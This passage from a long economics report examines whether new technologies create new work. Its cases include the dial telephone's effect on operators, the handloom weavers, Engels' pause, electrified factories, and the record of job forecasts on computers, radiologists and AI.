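| 1970 to 1980 | 0.2 per cent | −1.3 per cent | −0.8 per cent |

Autor's explanation is that employers pay extra for expertise only if it is both useful and scarce. Word processing was a scarce skill well into the 1990s, until almost anyone with a computer could do it. "New work gets old," he told MIT. A summary of the study by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative suggests that technology-linked work pays more because its skills are often more specialised and harder to find. If this is right, workers as a group will keep earning the extra pay only as long as new specialties keep appearing.

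The table's pay figures all come from 2011 to 2023, so it does not follow any job as it ages, and the specialties of the 1970s may never have paid extra. Autor and colleagues reply that the premium is smaller for older titles in both kinds of new work, which would be an odd coincidence if the newest jobs just happened to be better. In 1950, specialties that were new at the time also paid 1.4 per cent more than comparable jobs, which gives their argument some support. The economists can't tell whether the premium fades because more people learn the skill or because fewer employers want it.

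Another possibility is that new work attracts people who would earn more anywhere. To test this, the economists followed 1.8 million workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 one. Those who had been in new work in 1940 earned about 1 per cent more ten years later than similar workers, whether or not they were still in new work. Adjusting for each person's 1940 earnings reduced the difference to 0.7 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from chance. So skills learned in new work may have lasting value, but the evidence is thin.

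### The race between automation and new tasks

Automation may take over old work faster than new work appears. Acemoglu and Restrepo modeled this race in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), and their model has become a standard way of thinking about it. Autor sets out a simple version in *Automation, New Work, and Human Expertise* (2024).

All the tasks in the economy can be pictured along a line from N − 1 to N. The line always has a length of 1, so when new tasks join at the top, the oldest drop off the bottom. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. The further up the line a task is, the better people are at it compared with machines. In the simplest case, the economy spends the same amount on every equal stretch of the line, so the labour share is N − I, the length of the stretch that people do.

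Suppose that N is 1 and I is 0.4 at the start.

| | N | I | Tasks machines do | Tasks people do | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 |
| After automation | 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| After new tasks for people | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.6 |

Automation raises I by 0.1, so the labour share falls from 0.6 to 0.5. New tasks then raise N by 0.1 and bring the share back to 0.6. The labour share stays the same over time only if N and I rise at the same rate.

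Pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls, because automation also makes the economy more productive. Average pay in the model is the labour share multiplied by income per worker. If income per worker is $100 and the labour share is 60%, average pay is $60. If automation cuts the share to 50% but raises income per worker to $130, average pay rises to $65. If it raises income per worker to only $110, average pay falls to $55. The worst machines for workers are therefore the ones Autor calls "so-so", which are just good enough to replace people but hardly cheaper. New tasks help workers because they raise the labour share and, in this model, productivity.

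Labour's recovery in the last row of the table assumes that people are better than machines at the new tasks, at least compared with the old ones. If machines could do the new tasks as soon as they appeared, as a sufficiently capable AI might, the value of I would rise to 0.6 as N rose, and the labour share would stay at 0.5.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also explain why task creation (N) and automation (I) might keep pace with each other. In their full model, inventors choose whether to automate old tasks or create new ones. Automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, so inventors gain less from replacing people and more from creating new tasks for them. This pulls the labour share back towards its earlier level. If machines become cheap enough compared with workers, this correction fails and machines end up doing every task.

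For much of the twentieth century the American labour share was roughly constant, as the model predicts when new tasks keep pace with automation. Since the early 2000s it has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth. This would be consistent with automation outpacing new tasks, though economists have proposed other causes, such as growing profits.

The patent data suggest the same thing. From 1940 to 2018, 10 per cent more augmentation patents raised employment in an occupation by about 0.36 per cent over a decade, and 10 per cent more automation patents lowered it by about 0.42 per cent. Autor and colleagues found that automation harmed employment more after 1980 than before, while the benefit from augmentation did not grow. Augmentation also produced less new work after 1980, when 10 per cent more augmentation patents went with 1.4 per cent more new job titles over a decade, down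 from 2.6 per cent before. In their summary of the study, they say that this "tentatively suggests automation may be pulling ahead in this race".

They have reason to be tentative. Their measure of patents is better at ranking occupations than at measuring how much technology each one faced, which makes it hard to compare the two periods. No one can subtract patents from job titles to find how far N has moved relative to I. The estimates also compare occupations, so they leave out jobs that appear elsewhere when automation makes products cheaper and customers spend the savings on other things.

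## Who got the new jobs, and how long did it take?

Patents and job titles can help explain why an occupation grows or shrinks, but to learn what happens to the people in it, economists have to follow individual workers for years. They have managed this for only a few occupations, including telephone operators. The telephone network created many of these jobs, and machines then took over most of the work in one American city after another.

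### A mass occupation for young women

Early telephones had no dials, so an operator at the local exchange connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The first operators were mostly men, but AT&T soon decided that young women suited the work better. It wanted operators who heard well, did arithmetic quickly and were polite to irritable customers. It hired no Black operators until after 1940.

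By 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024, *Answering the Call of Automation*). The job paid better than factory work, but up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so many more women worked as operators at some point than at any one time. Among white American-born women born around 1900, nearly 14 per cent did so.

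As the network grew, operators eventually became too expensive. Ten subscribers can make 45 connections, but a thousand can make almost 500,000, and in a large city one call might pass through several operators. Automatic switching had existed since the 1890s, and in 1917 AT&T's engineers began recommending it for large cities. Turning a dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to the right line. Preparing an exchange for the change took two or three years, and the change itself took a few minutes. By 1940, 60 per cent of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials, but the last exchanges changed over only in 1978.

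### Tracing women through the census

Feigenbaum and Gross studied the women who were operators when their city changed to dial, and the younger women who might have become operators later. They took the dates of the changeovers from AT&T's records and from local newspapers, which printed the day readers should start dialling. They concentrated on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because smaller cities usually changed over all at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had changed to dial.

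Larger cities tended to switch to dial first, so the economists compared cities of similar size that had and had not switched, before and after the change. Employment, marriage and schooling among young women had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand. Timing also depended on local managers' decisions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not until March 1939.

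Census totals were enough to study the younger women, but the operators themselves were harder to follow from one census to the next, because most women changed their surname when they married. The economists got around this by using FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' family trees.

In this way the economists traced about 16,000 operators from the 1920 census to the 1930 one, and 11,000 from 1930 to 1940, or roughly one in six. They compared these operators with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods. Women whose descendants research family history are not a random sample, so the economists gave more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace.

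### The young women who came later

When a city changed to dial, the number of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost at once. Across the country, though, the telephone industry had more operators in 1940 (about 153,000) than in 1920 (about 135,000), because the network had grown and companies still needed people for long-distance calls and enquiries. They preferred experienced women for this work, so dialling mainly removed entry-level jobs, and the share of operators who were young, white and American-born fell from 69 to 28 per cent.

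Later cohorts of young women were about as likely to have a job as before. The table gives the estimated effect of the change to dial on where they worked.

| Occupation | Change in share of young working women, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |

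In a Cato Institute summary of an earlier draft, Feigenbaum and Gross reported that women aged 19 to 22 found jobs that paid about the same as operating a switchboard, while those aged 16 to 18 more often ended up in lower-paid jobs. Teenagers were especially likely to go into restaurant work.

The finding that employment did not fall is somewhat uncertain. The estimated change in the employment rate is almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. The lost operator jobs came to 0.66 points, so by the usual statistical standard the economists can't quite rule out that employment fell by the full number of lost jobs. The growth in typing and restaurant work is better evidence that most of the women found other work.

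The new jobs did not come from the dial telephone. Telephone companies did not hire more young women for other roles, and they usually raised their prices after switching to dial. Dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year for each telephone. The young women do not seem to have pushed other workers out of typing or waitressing. The wage data show no fall in pay, but they are too rough to rule out a change of up to 10 per cent.

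Feigenbaum and Gross concluded that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone companies no longer hired, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts. Their best evidence is that most of the extra typists and secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed any before. For example, a doctor might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, and "medical stenographer" became a job title in this period.

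This test of new work is looser than the census index. A law firm's first typist could count as new work in one town even if typists were common in law firms elsewhere. The economists found no similar pattern among restaurant workers, who account for the largest part of the growth. Many of the replacement jobs may therefore have been more of the same work.

### The women who lost their jobs

The operators did worse than the women who came after them. Ten years later, those whose city had changed to dial were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be telephone operators than those in other cities. Few of them moved to a private switchboard or another job in the telephone industry.

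Operators who were over 25 at the start lost most, and were about 7 percentage points less likely to be in paid work a decade later. For younger operators this effect was smaller and less certain. Among operators of all ages who still had a job, the change to dial raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paid occupation by about 10 percentage points. Their occupations typically paid about 5 per cent less than those of operators from other cities. These pay comparisons use women's 1939 earnings in each occupation, because earlier censuses did not ask about wages.

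A survey by the US Women's Bureau, published in 1933, covered 78 women in two cities who had lost their jobs to dialling. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. The other 27 had found no work or were not looking for it. Many of those with jobs had spent time unemployed and now earned less than before.

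Most operators would have left the job within ten years anyway, usually to marry, so the average loss was modest, but it was much larger for those who had wanted to stay. Switchboard work was one of the few jobs open to women that could become a career, and experienced operators' skills were worth little elsewhere.

Young women's employment could recover even if the displaced telephone operators never did, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 young women in a town have jobs, 40 of them as operators, and dialling removes 30 of those jobs. Ten years later, a new generation of 1,000 young women have jobs, with 30 more typists and waitresses than before. These women were at school when dialling arrived, so their employment rate would be back to normal even if none of the 30 displaced operators had ever worked again.

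### Where the recovery was weaker

Later cohorts did not recover everywhere. In cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, the change to dial was more likely to reduce young women's employment. Factories there hired mainly men, so these cities probably created fewer office jobs for women. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment also fell after the change, and it fell more where the slump was worse. Employers have little reason to find new uses for workers when sales are collapsing.

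Feigenbaum and Gross caution that dialling affected a small share of all workers compared with technologies such as software, robots or AI. Even among young white women, it removed only about 2 per cent of jobs. They could also find other work more easily than most women, since many employers would not hire Black women for the same posts, and office work was growing quickly. But the jobs in each city disappeared almost overnight, which gave people less time to adjust than most automation does. The case is good evidence that a growing economy can absorb the young people who would have entered one occupation, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if many occupations shrank together.

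### Gains that waited for new factories

An automatic telephone exchange worked from its first day, but electric motors brought factories little benefit until owners redesigned the buildings around them. According to David (1990), motors provided only about 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery around 1900.

At first, many factories used "group drive", in which one motor turned a shaft that powered several machines through belts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain how factories changed under "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so factories could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could place machines in the order of the work instead of wherever a shaft could reach, and could rearrange one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983),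 in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that the energy saved mattered less than the extra output firms got from the same labour and equipment.

The gains came late but were widespread. For about three decades, American manufacturers had increased their output per unit of labour and capital by less than 1 per cent a year, but between 1919 and 1929 the rate was more than 5 per cent. The rate rose in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

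Pay rose too. Adjusted for prices, industrial workers earned 50 to 70 per cent more per hour after 1920 than a decade earlier. But David and Wright trace this mainly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which the First World War interrupted and Congress then restricted. Employers could no longer count on a steady supply of new workers, so they hired more carefully and tried to keep people longer. The redesigned factories also made reliable workers more valuable, because one interruption could now disrupt the whole flow of production. If immigration had continued at its earlier rate, wages might have risen less, even with the same motors.

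### Engels' pause

British workers seem to have waited even longer to benefit from the early Industrial Revolution. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 of industrialists "who grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, or what workers could buy with their pay, rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

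Allen's explanation is that Britain had too little capital to make full use of its inventions. Every new industrial job needed tools and buildings, and a growing population also needed houses and towns. Employers could seldom make up for missing equipment by hiring more people. Because capital was scarce, its yearly return rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the mid-nineteenth.

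Higher profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. At that rate, savings provide 4 per cent of national income for investment when profits are 20 per cent of it, and 8 per cent when profits are 40 per cent. By the middle of the century Britain had built up enough capital for wages to rise along with output. Population growth delayed the rise in wages, because each new worker needed equipment and housing. When Allen removed population growth from his model, wages kept up with output much better.

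Historians disagree about how large the gap was. The table gives the main estimates for 1780 to 1840, from *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020).

| Estimate | Growth, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46 per cent |
| Output per worker, newer data | 38 per cent |
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein | 12 per cent |
| Real wages, Feinstein's wages with Allen's price index | 18 per cent |
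| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35 per cent |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5 per cent |

The estimates differ because the historians used different prices and different kinds of pay. Allen, in *Pessimism Preserved*, combined what he thought were the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's price indexes and got a result much closer to Feinstein's. He replied to Clark that even Clark's wage figures show a pause, though a milder one. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?*, used the pay of workers hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a day labourer worked. They concluded that estimates based on daily wages understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

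Crafts used Allen's wage series but found a smaller gap between the growth of output per worker and that of real wages. He estimated that output per worker rose by 44 per cent between 1770 and 1840, while real wages rose by 27 per cent. By 1850 wages had nearly caught up.

Crafts also disputes Allen's claim that the labour share fell. Cotton cloth and other British manufactures were becoming cheaper, but workers spent much of their pay on other things. Suppose a mill pays the same wage as before while the price of its cloth falls by 10 per cent. The wage is now worth more cloth, so labour may be getting a larger share of what the mill makes, but the worker can't buy any more bread. When Crafts measured wages against the prices of what Britain produced, the labour share rose slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. Allen's figures show a fall from 56 to 44 per cent. Crafts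 agrees that the share of profits grew, but finds that the gain came from landowners' share.

Crafts's case is stronger on the labour share, because he had yearly data on output and prices that Allen lacked. But both find that workers' purchasing power trailed output for decades. If Crafts is right, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity grew slowly, and steam power had not yet made much difference.

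### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show what happened to people whose trade a machine destroyed. Handloom weavers gained from spinning machines before they lost their trade to another machine. Spinning machines made yarn cheap and plentiful from the 1770s, and many people who had spun at home turned to weaving. According to Crafts, the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their pay rose from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805.

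Then factories began to install power looms, each of which could do the work of 10 to 20 handweavers. Spinners had been able to move into weaving, but the weavers had no similar work to move into because the new factories needed few people, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*. By 1830 weavers' pay was back to 75 pence a week, and by 1850 only 43,000 handweavers remained.

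The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book accepting that machinery could "render the population redundant" and make workers worse off.

Yet the economy was creating better jobs in the same years. Crafts reports that the number of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 per cent of all families. These totals do not show how many of the families had once made their living by weaving. A weaver who was 20 in 1805, when pay peaked, was 45 by the time it had fallen by nearly three-quarters, and 65 by 1850, when wages in general had almost caught up with output.

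## How well did earlier forecasters foresee new work?

Governments now publish job forecasts for people choosing an occupation, and economists have checked how many came true. Other researchers have done the same for old predictions about telephones and computers. These studies are better evidence than the familiar lists of foolish predictions, which leave out the predictions that were right.

Forecasters have done best at predicting what a technology will be able to do, at least in fields where the technology was already getting steadily cheaper and better. They have often been badly wrong about how fast it would spread. Their forecasts of which jobs would follow have been fairly good for broad groups of occupations and poor for single ones. This ranking is a judgement, because nobody has scored all three kinds of forecast on the same scale.

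### Predictions about the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool ran a research programme on communications policy at MIT. According to ibiblio, an online library, his *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) examined early predictions by experts and others about how the telephone would affect people's lives. He wanted to know who had been right and what method they had used.

The forecasters who did well generally understood the technology and had also thought about who would pay for it. Elisha Gray understood the technology well enough to come within hours of beating Alexander Graham Bell to the patent office, but he wrote in 1875 that the "talking telegraph" had no commercial value, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*. Bell wrote to investors in 1878 about running wires from homes and shops to a central office, and suggested employing a man in each office to connect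 any two of them. He therefore foresaw the operator's job, but he gave no hint that it would become a mass occupation for young women. He also had an advantage over most forecasters, since his company could build what he described.

Many people expected the telephone to also be a broadcasting service. In 1893 Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper in Hungary that offered news, share prices and evening concerts. American Heritage reports that it gained more than 6,000 subscribers. These forecasters were right about what the telephone could do, but radio later did it better. Marconi made the opposite mistake, expecting people to use radio mainly for private messages.

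Pool warned that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction". Scoring a forecast about the telephone's social effects requires knowing what the telephone caused. Someone might have predicted, for example, that it would let firms move their offices away from their factories. Even if firms then did so, better trains may have been part of the reason.

### What Western Union turned down

The most famous story of a failure to foresee the telephone's future is partly legend. In the usual version, William Orton, the president of Western Union, refused in late 1876 to buy Bell's patents for $100,000 and asked what use the company could make of "an electrical toy". Many retellings also include an internal memo calling Bell's plan "idiotic".

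The memo is a fabrication, according to Wondermark's *True Stuff*. It was supposedly addressed to Chauncey Depew as president of Western Union, but Depew was a railway lawyer who did not hold that post. The text seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, when an engineer combined two versions that other engineers had passed around.

The evidence that Bell's side made an offer is better, but patchy. *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder 2002) cites letters by Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's main backer, which suggest that he negotiated with Western Union from October 1876 to December 1877. The letterbooks of Orton and his successor mention no such talks before February 1878. The price of $100,000 comes from Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, who told the story almost forty years later.

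Historians also disagree about Orton's motives. Hubbard wanted Congress to fund a rival telegraph network, and *WU v. Bell* (2010), a blog post about a historian's account, suggests that Orton's dislike of Hubbard may have played a part. But Hochfelder found that the two were friendly and Orton once took Hubbard home to dinner.

Refusing made business sense at the time. Western Union earned most of its money from short commercial messages and could send four at once over one wire, while Bell's telephone carried one conversation over a short distance. Hubbard himself wrote in January 1878 that he doubted anyone could make a valuable instrument under Bell's 1876 patents. Western Union also bought Gray's rival patents and paid Thomas Edison to develop a telephone, so Orton can't have thought the invention worthless. He may have underestimated the market, but the surviving evidence doesn't show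 how large he expected it to become.

### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts score each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (an absurd one). A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

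*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for Open Philanthropy, found that about 45 of the 100 forecasts were correct. The best included cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers throughout business. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80 per cent of those in computing and communication were right. In every other field, fewer than about 50 per cent were right. He argues that computing and communication had already been getting cheaper and more capable for years, so forecasters could extend the trend. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which led to further improvements.

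The 80 per cent may rest on only about a dozen forecasts, since the 100 forecasts are divided among nine fields. It may also be due as much to easier questions as to better foresight. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were, so we can't tell which forecasts were bold. Some forecasts were also so vague that the judges disagreed about whether they had come true.

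Kahn and Wiener were much too confident about their list of 100 innovations. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the forecasts. This might have meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance, so Muehlhauser compared the list with their second one, of 25 less likely innovations. They called these "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or a probability between 17 and 83 per cent. If they thought everything on the first list was likelier than that, they should have expected at least 83 of the 100 to come true.

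The forecasts were about innovations, so even when they were correct, readers had to guess what jobs would follow. Someone who believed in 1967 that every business would use computers might have expected the number of programmers to keep rising. But the number of Americans classed as computer programmers in official statistics fell by 41 per cent between 2008 and 2018.

### How fast a technology spreads

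New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users, which gives an S-shaped curve over time. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* describes methods that fit such a curve to early data to predict when a new product will replace an old one.

One of these methods assumes that the ratio of a new product's sales to the old one's grows at a steady rate. Suppose the new product has 1 per cent of the market and the old one has 99 per cent. The new product will reach half the market in about seven years if the ratio doubles every year, and in about 13 years if it doubles every two years. Early sales are small and irregular, so a forecaster can easily confuse the two rates.

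The method also requires an existing market for the new product to replace. Mobile phones did far more than replace fixed ones, which may be one reason AT&T's projection for 2000 was about 120 times too low.

Forecasters have also expected technologies to spread faster than they did. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that driverless cars would be widely available within five years. The same year a San Francisco start-up showed a machine that it said could make 350 hamburgers an hour, and some writers concluded that fast-food employment might fall by a quarter or a half by about 2030. Employment in fast-food and counter jobs instead rose by almost 30 per cent between 2008 and 2018. People remember these forecasts because they were wrong, so they show how large the errors can be but not how common they are.

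### Official job projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for hundreds of occupations. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) explains the method. The bureau projects the size of the population and the economy, then how much each industry will sell and how many workers it will need. Finally, it divides those workers among occupations. In 2019, for example, 25.8 per cent of scheduled airlines' workers were flight attendants. If the bureau expected airlines to employ 500,000 people in the same proportions, it would project 129,000 flight attendants.

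This method can only divide workers among occupations already on the bureau's list. New specialties appear, at best, as growth in an older occupation. The official projections therefore test how well economists foresee changes in existing work, which should be easier than foreseeing new work.

The bureau's record is modest even on that easier task. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014 to 2024 reports that the bureau was right 86 per cent of the time about whether an occupational group would grow or shrink. But only four of the 22 broadest groups shrank, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right for 18, or 82 per cent. The bureau expected occupations to grow by 6.5 per cent on average, and they grew by 12.9 per cent. It also compared its projections with a simple rule that every occupation keeps its share of total employment. The bureau's projections were closer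 for 475 occupations, and the rule was closer for 345.

Projections for single states were much worse. The Cleveland Fed's *Estimating Occupational Employment* (2026) compares projections with actual growth for 647 occupations in 36 states over the same decade. The average occupation grew by 8.3 per cent, but the national projections were off by 28.2 percentage points on average. They got the direction right about 60 per cent of the time. Some of the error came from the pandemic, which forecasters could not have been expected to foresee in 2014.

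Extending past trends had worked for computers but failed for jobs. When the Cleveland Fed's economists assumed that each occupation would keep growing as it had from 2009 to 2014, the average error rose to 34.7 points, and the past trend had almost no relation to later growth. The cost of computing had fallen steadily for decades, but employment in an occupation can reverse direction when customers, rules or foreign competitors change.

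In 2022 BLS checked its projections for 27 occupations that writers on automation often named as vulnerable. The table shows some of the largest errors.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008 to 2018 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −11.1 per cent | −50.9 per cent |
| Computer programmers | −2.9 per cent | −41.3 per cent |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1 per cent | −20.5 per cent |
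| Labourers and stock movers | −0.8 per cent | +27.5 per cent |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2 per cent | +49.4 per cent |
| The whole group | +7.8 per cent | +7.5 per cent |

The projection for the whole group was almost exactly right because the errors cancelled out. Such a projection helps a government plan for the whole workforce, but it doesn't help someone choose a career.

Telemarketing is the clearest miss. In 2010 the bureau projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7 per cent over the next decade. By 2020 it had fallen by almost half, according to Atalay. The bureau's economists think the main causes were caller ID and official do-not-call lists, rather than automated calls. The bureau also projected a small fall in jobs for stock movers, but they rose by 636,500, probably because of online shopping. Many of these were the kind of job that Press and Civille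 had not expected in the 1990s.

Data scientist, a job title that became common only in the 2010s, is the nearest thing to a test of whether forecasters foresaw new work. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the number of data scientists grew by 553 per cent, against a projected 23 per cent. He concluded that the bureau usually gets the direction of change right but underestimates the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two or three.

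Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, found that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had projected broad trends fairly well but had not become more accurate over 50 years of changes in its methods. BLS reports that its projections for 2008 to 2018 were right only 52 per cent of the time about which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole.

### The 47 per cent

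Forecasts of job losses have missed too. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, with advice from machine-learning experts. They then identified traits that the safe occupations shared, such as a need for originality, persuasion or caring for others, and used those traits to score the risk for 702 occupations.

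Many readers took the estimate to mean that 47 per cent of all jobs would disappear. Over 20 years, that would mean losing about 27 per cent each decade. BLS found that only 15 per cent of occupations, with 9 per cent of jobs, shrank by at least 25 per cent a decade between 1999 and 2018. Employment in the 27 supposedly vulnerable occupations rose from 31.2 million in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2019, and their share of all jobs stayed about the same.

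But Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines might be able to do, not how many employers would cut. A fairer test is whether the occupations they ranked as riskier did worse, and they did. Atalay found that Frey and Osborne's scores accounted for 18.5 per cent of the differences in growth between occupations from 2010 to 2019, compared with 25.6 per cent for the bureau's projections and about a third for the two together. Much of this success came from a trend economists already knew about, because the occupations ranked riskiest were mostly those with the most routine work, which computers had been taking over for decades.

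The bureau's check also has limits. The bureau was testing rival forecasts against its own, and its data on actual employment end in 2019, well before the 20 years were up. It remarked in 2022 that code written by AI often failed or needed human correction, and it projected 20 per cent more interpreters and translators by 2029. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. The bureau now acknowledges that its projections assume technology will keep changing jobs at about the same rate as in the past, and that AI may progress faster.

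### The radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it completely obvious that deep learning, software that learns patterns from examples, would outperform them within five years, according to Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*.

He was partly right about what the software would be able to do. A Spanish radiologist told Xataka that AI is now about as good as an ordinary radiologist or an emergency doctor at reading chest and bone scans in emergency departments, though not as good as a specialist.

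Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, at least for the first ten years. The number of radiologists treating American patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, according to American Medical Association figures cited by BLS. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Hospitals are also short of the technicians who operate the scanners. In November 2026 the San Francisco Bay Area needed 600 more of them, according to Jones (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

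Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also weigh a patient's symptoms and history and decide what needs treatment, and European law requires a doctor to supervise diagnostic AI. Al Bayan's *توقّعوا نهايتهم فارتفعت رواتبهم..مهنة تهزم نبوءات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the software made scans faster and cheaper, so doctors ordered more of them. The software also raises false alarms, such as mistaking a nipple for a possible tumour on a chest X-ray, which can lead to further tests. Al Bayan reports that Hinton has since said he meant the task of reading scans, not the whole profession.

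Much of this explanation comes from radiologists, who have an interest in saying that nobody can replace them. Their pay may be high partly because hospitals train so few new radiologists. The explanation also holds only as long as software cannot do the rest of the job. One economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs would be reasonably safe as long as AI did not make a "quantum leap" to something like artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever a person's mind can.

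## What can a handful of past cases prove about a new one?

Forecasters have been bad at naming future occupations, so economists who are hopeful about jobs usually argue from the general record of past technologies. In Marketplace's *Nobel laureate Peter Howitt on the transformative power of AI* (2025), Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on innovation and growth, says that steam, electricity and other general-purpose technologies destroyed many jobs but in the end "created new jobs that were never even thought of before". He sees no good reason yet to expect AI to be different.

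His argument has three steps:

1. Every major technology of the past brought new work.
2. AI is another technology of that kind.
3. AI will therefore bring new work too, even though nobody can name it.

The argument also assumes that people will do the new work, and that there will be enough of it to make up for what they lose.

Whether the past cases count as successes depends on the test. If the test is whether new job titles appear afterwards, every technology will pass, because titles such as "tattooer" appear for reasons unrelated to technology. A stricter test is whether the people who lost their work found equally good jobs within their working lives. The handloom weavers did not, and neither did many of the older telephone operators whom dialling displaced.

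### Two centuries of false alarms

*The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces the fear of machines back to the eighteenth century. In 1772 the writer Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see sawmills that would "exclude the labour of thousands of the human race". In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, expected machines to displace workers faster than employers could rehire them. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2 per cent of the world's workforce might be needed to produce all the goods people wanted, but billions of people were still working in 2025.

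Mokyr and his co-authors explain why early alarms were wrong. Nineteenth-century machines could replace only some human activities, and factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also created new products and industries, which economists of the time largely missed. A handloom weaver's child could become an engineer or a telegraph operator.

This explanation is less reassuring about AI than the record alone, because it depends on what earlier machines could not do. Mokyr and colleagues point out that the machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason, read, compare or make quick decisions. They wrote in 2015 that if AI kept improving, it was "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different for large parts of the labour market.

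The economists still thought lasting mass unemployment very unlikely, partly because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that two parties gain if each specialises in what it does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. It suggests that people will have useful work, but does not guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on. The economists thought governments might have to top up some workers' wages.

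Mokyr, who shared the Nobel Prize with Howitt, gave the same answer in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 49* (2025). Asked whether this time would be different, he replied "basically: No". He said his grandmother could not have understood in 1910 what a video game designer or a cyber security expert was. He also expects a shortage of workers, because populations are ageing and people work fewer hours over their lives. This second argument does not rely on precedent, and it assumes that AI will not fill the gap.

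A few weeks later, according to IVA's *Lessons of history are almost completely useless!* (2025), he told an audience at the Swedish engineering academy that life today is too different from the past for history's lessons to be of much use. He was talking about life in general rather than jobs, but the remark is hard to reconcile with a forecast drawn from history.

### Networks that left little work behind

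The telegraph, the internet and app stores are famous because they succeeded. New networks that did not create work are hard to remember, so anyone who studies only famous cases will find that new networks create work.

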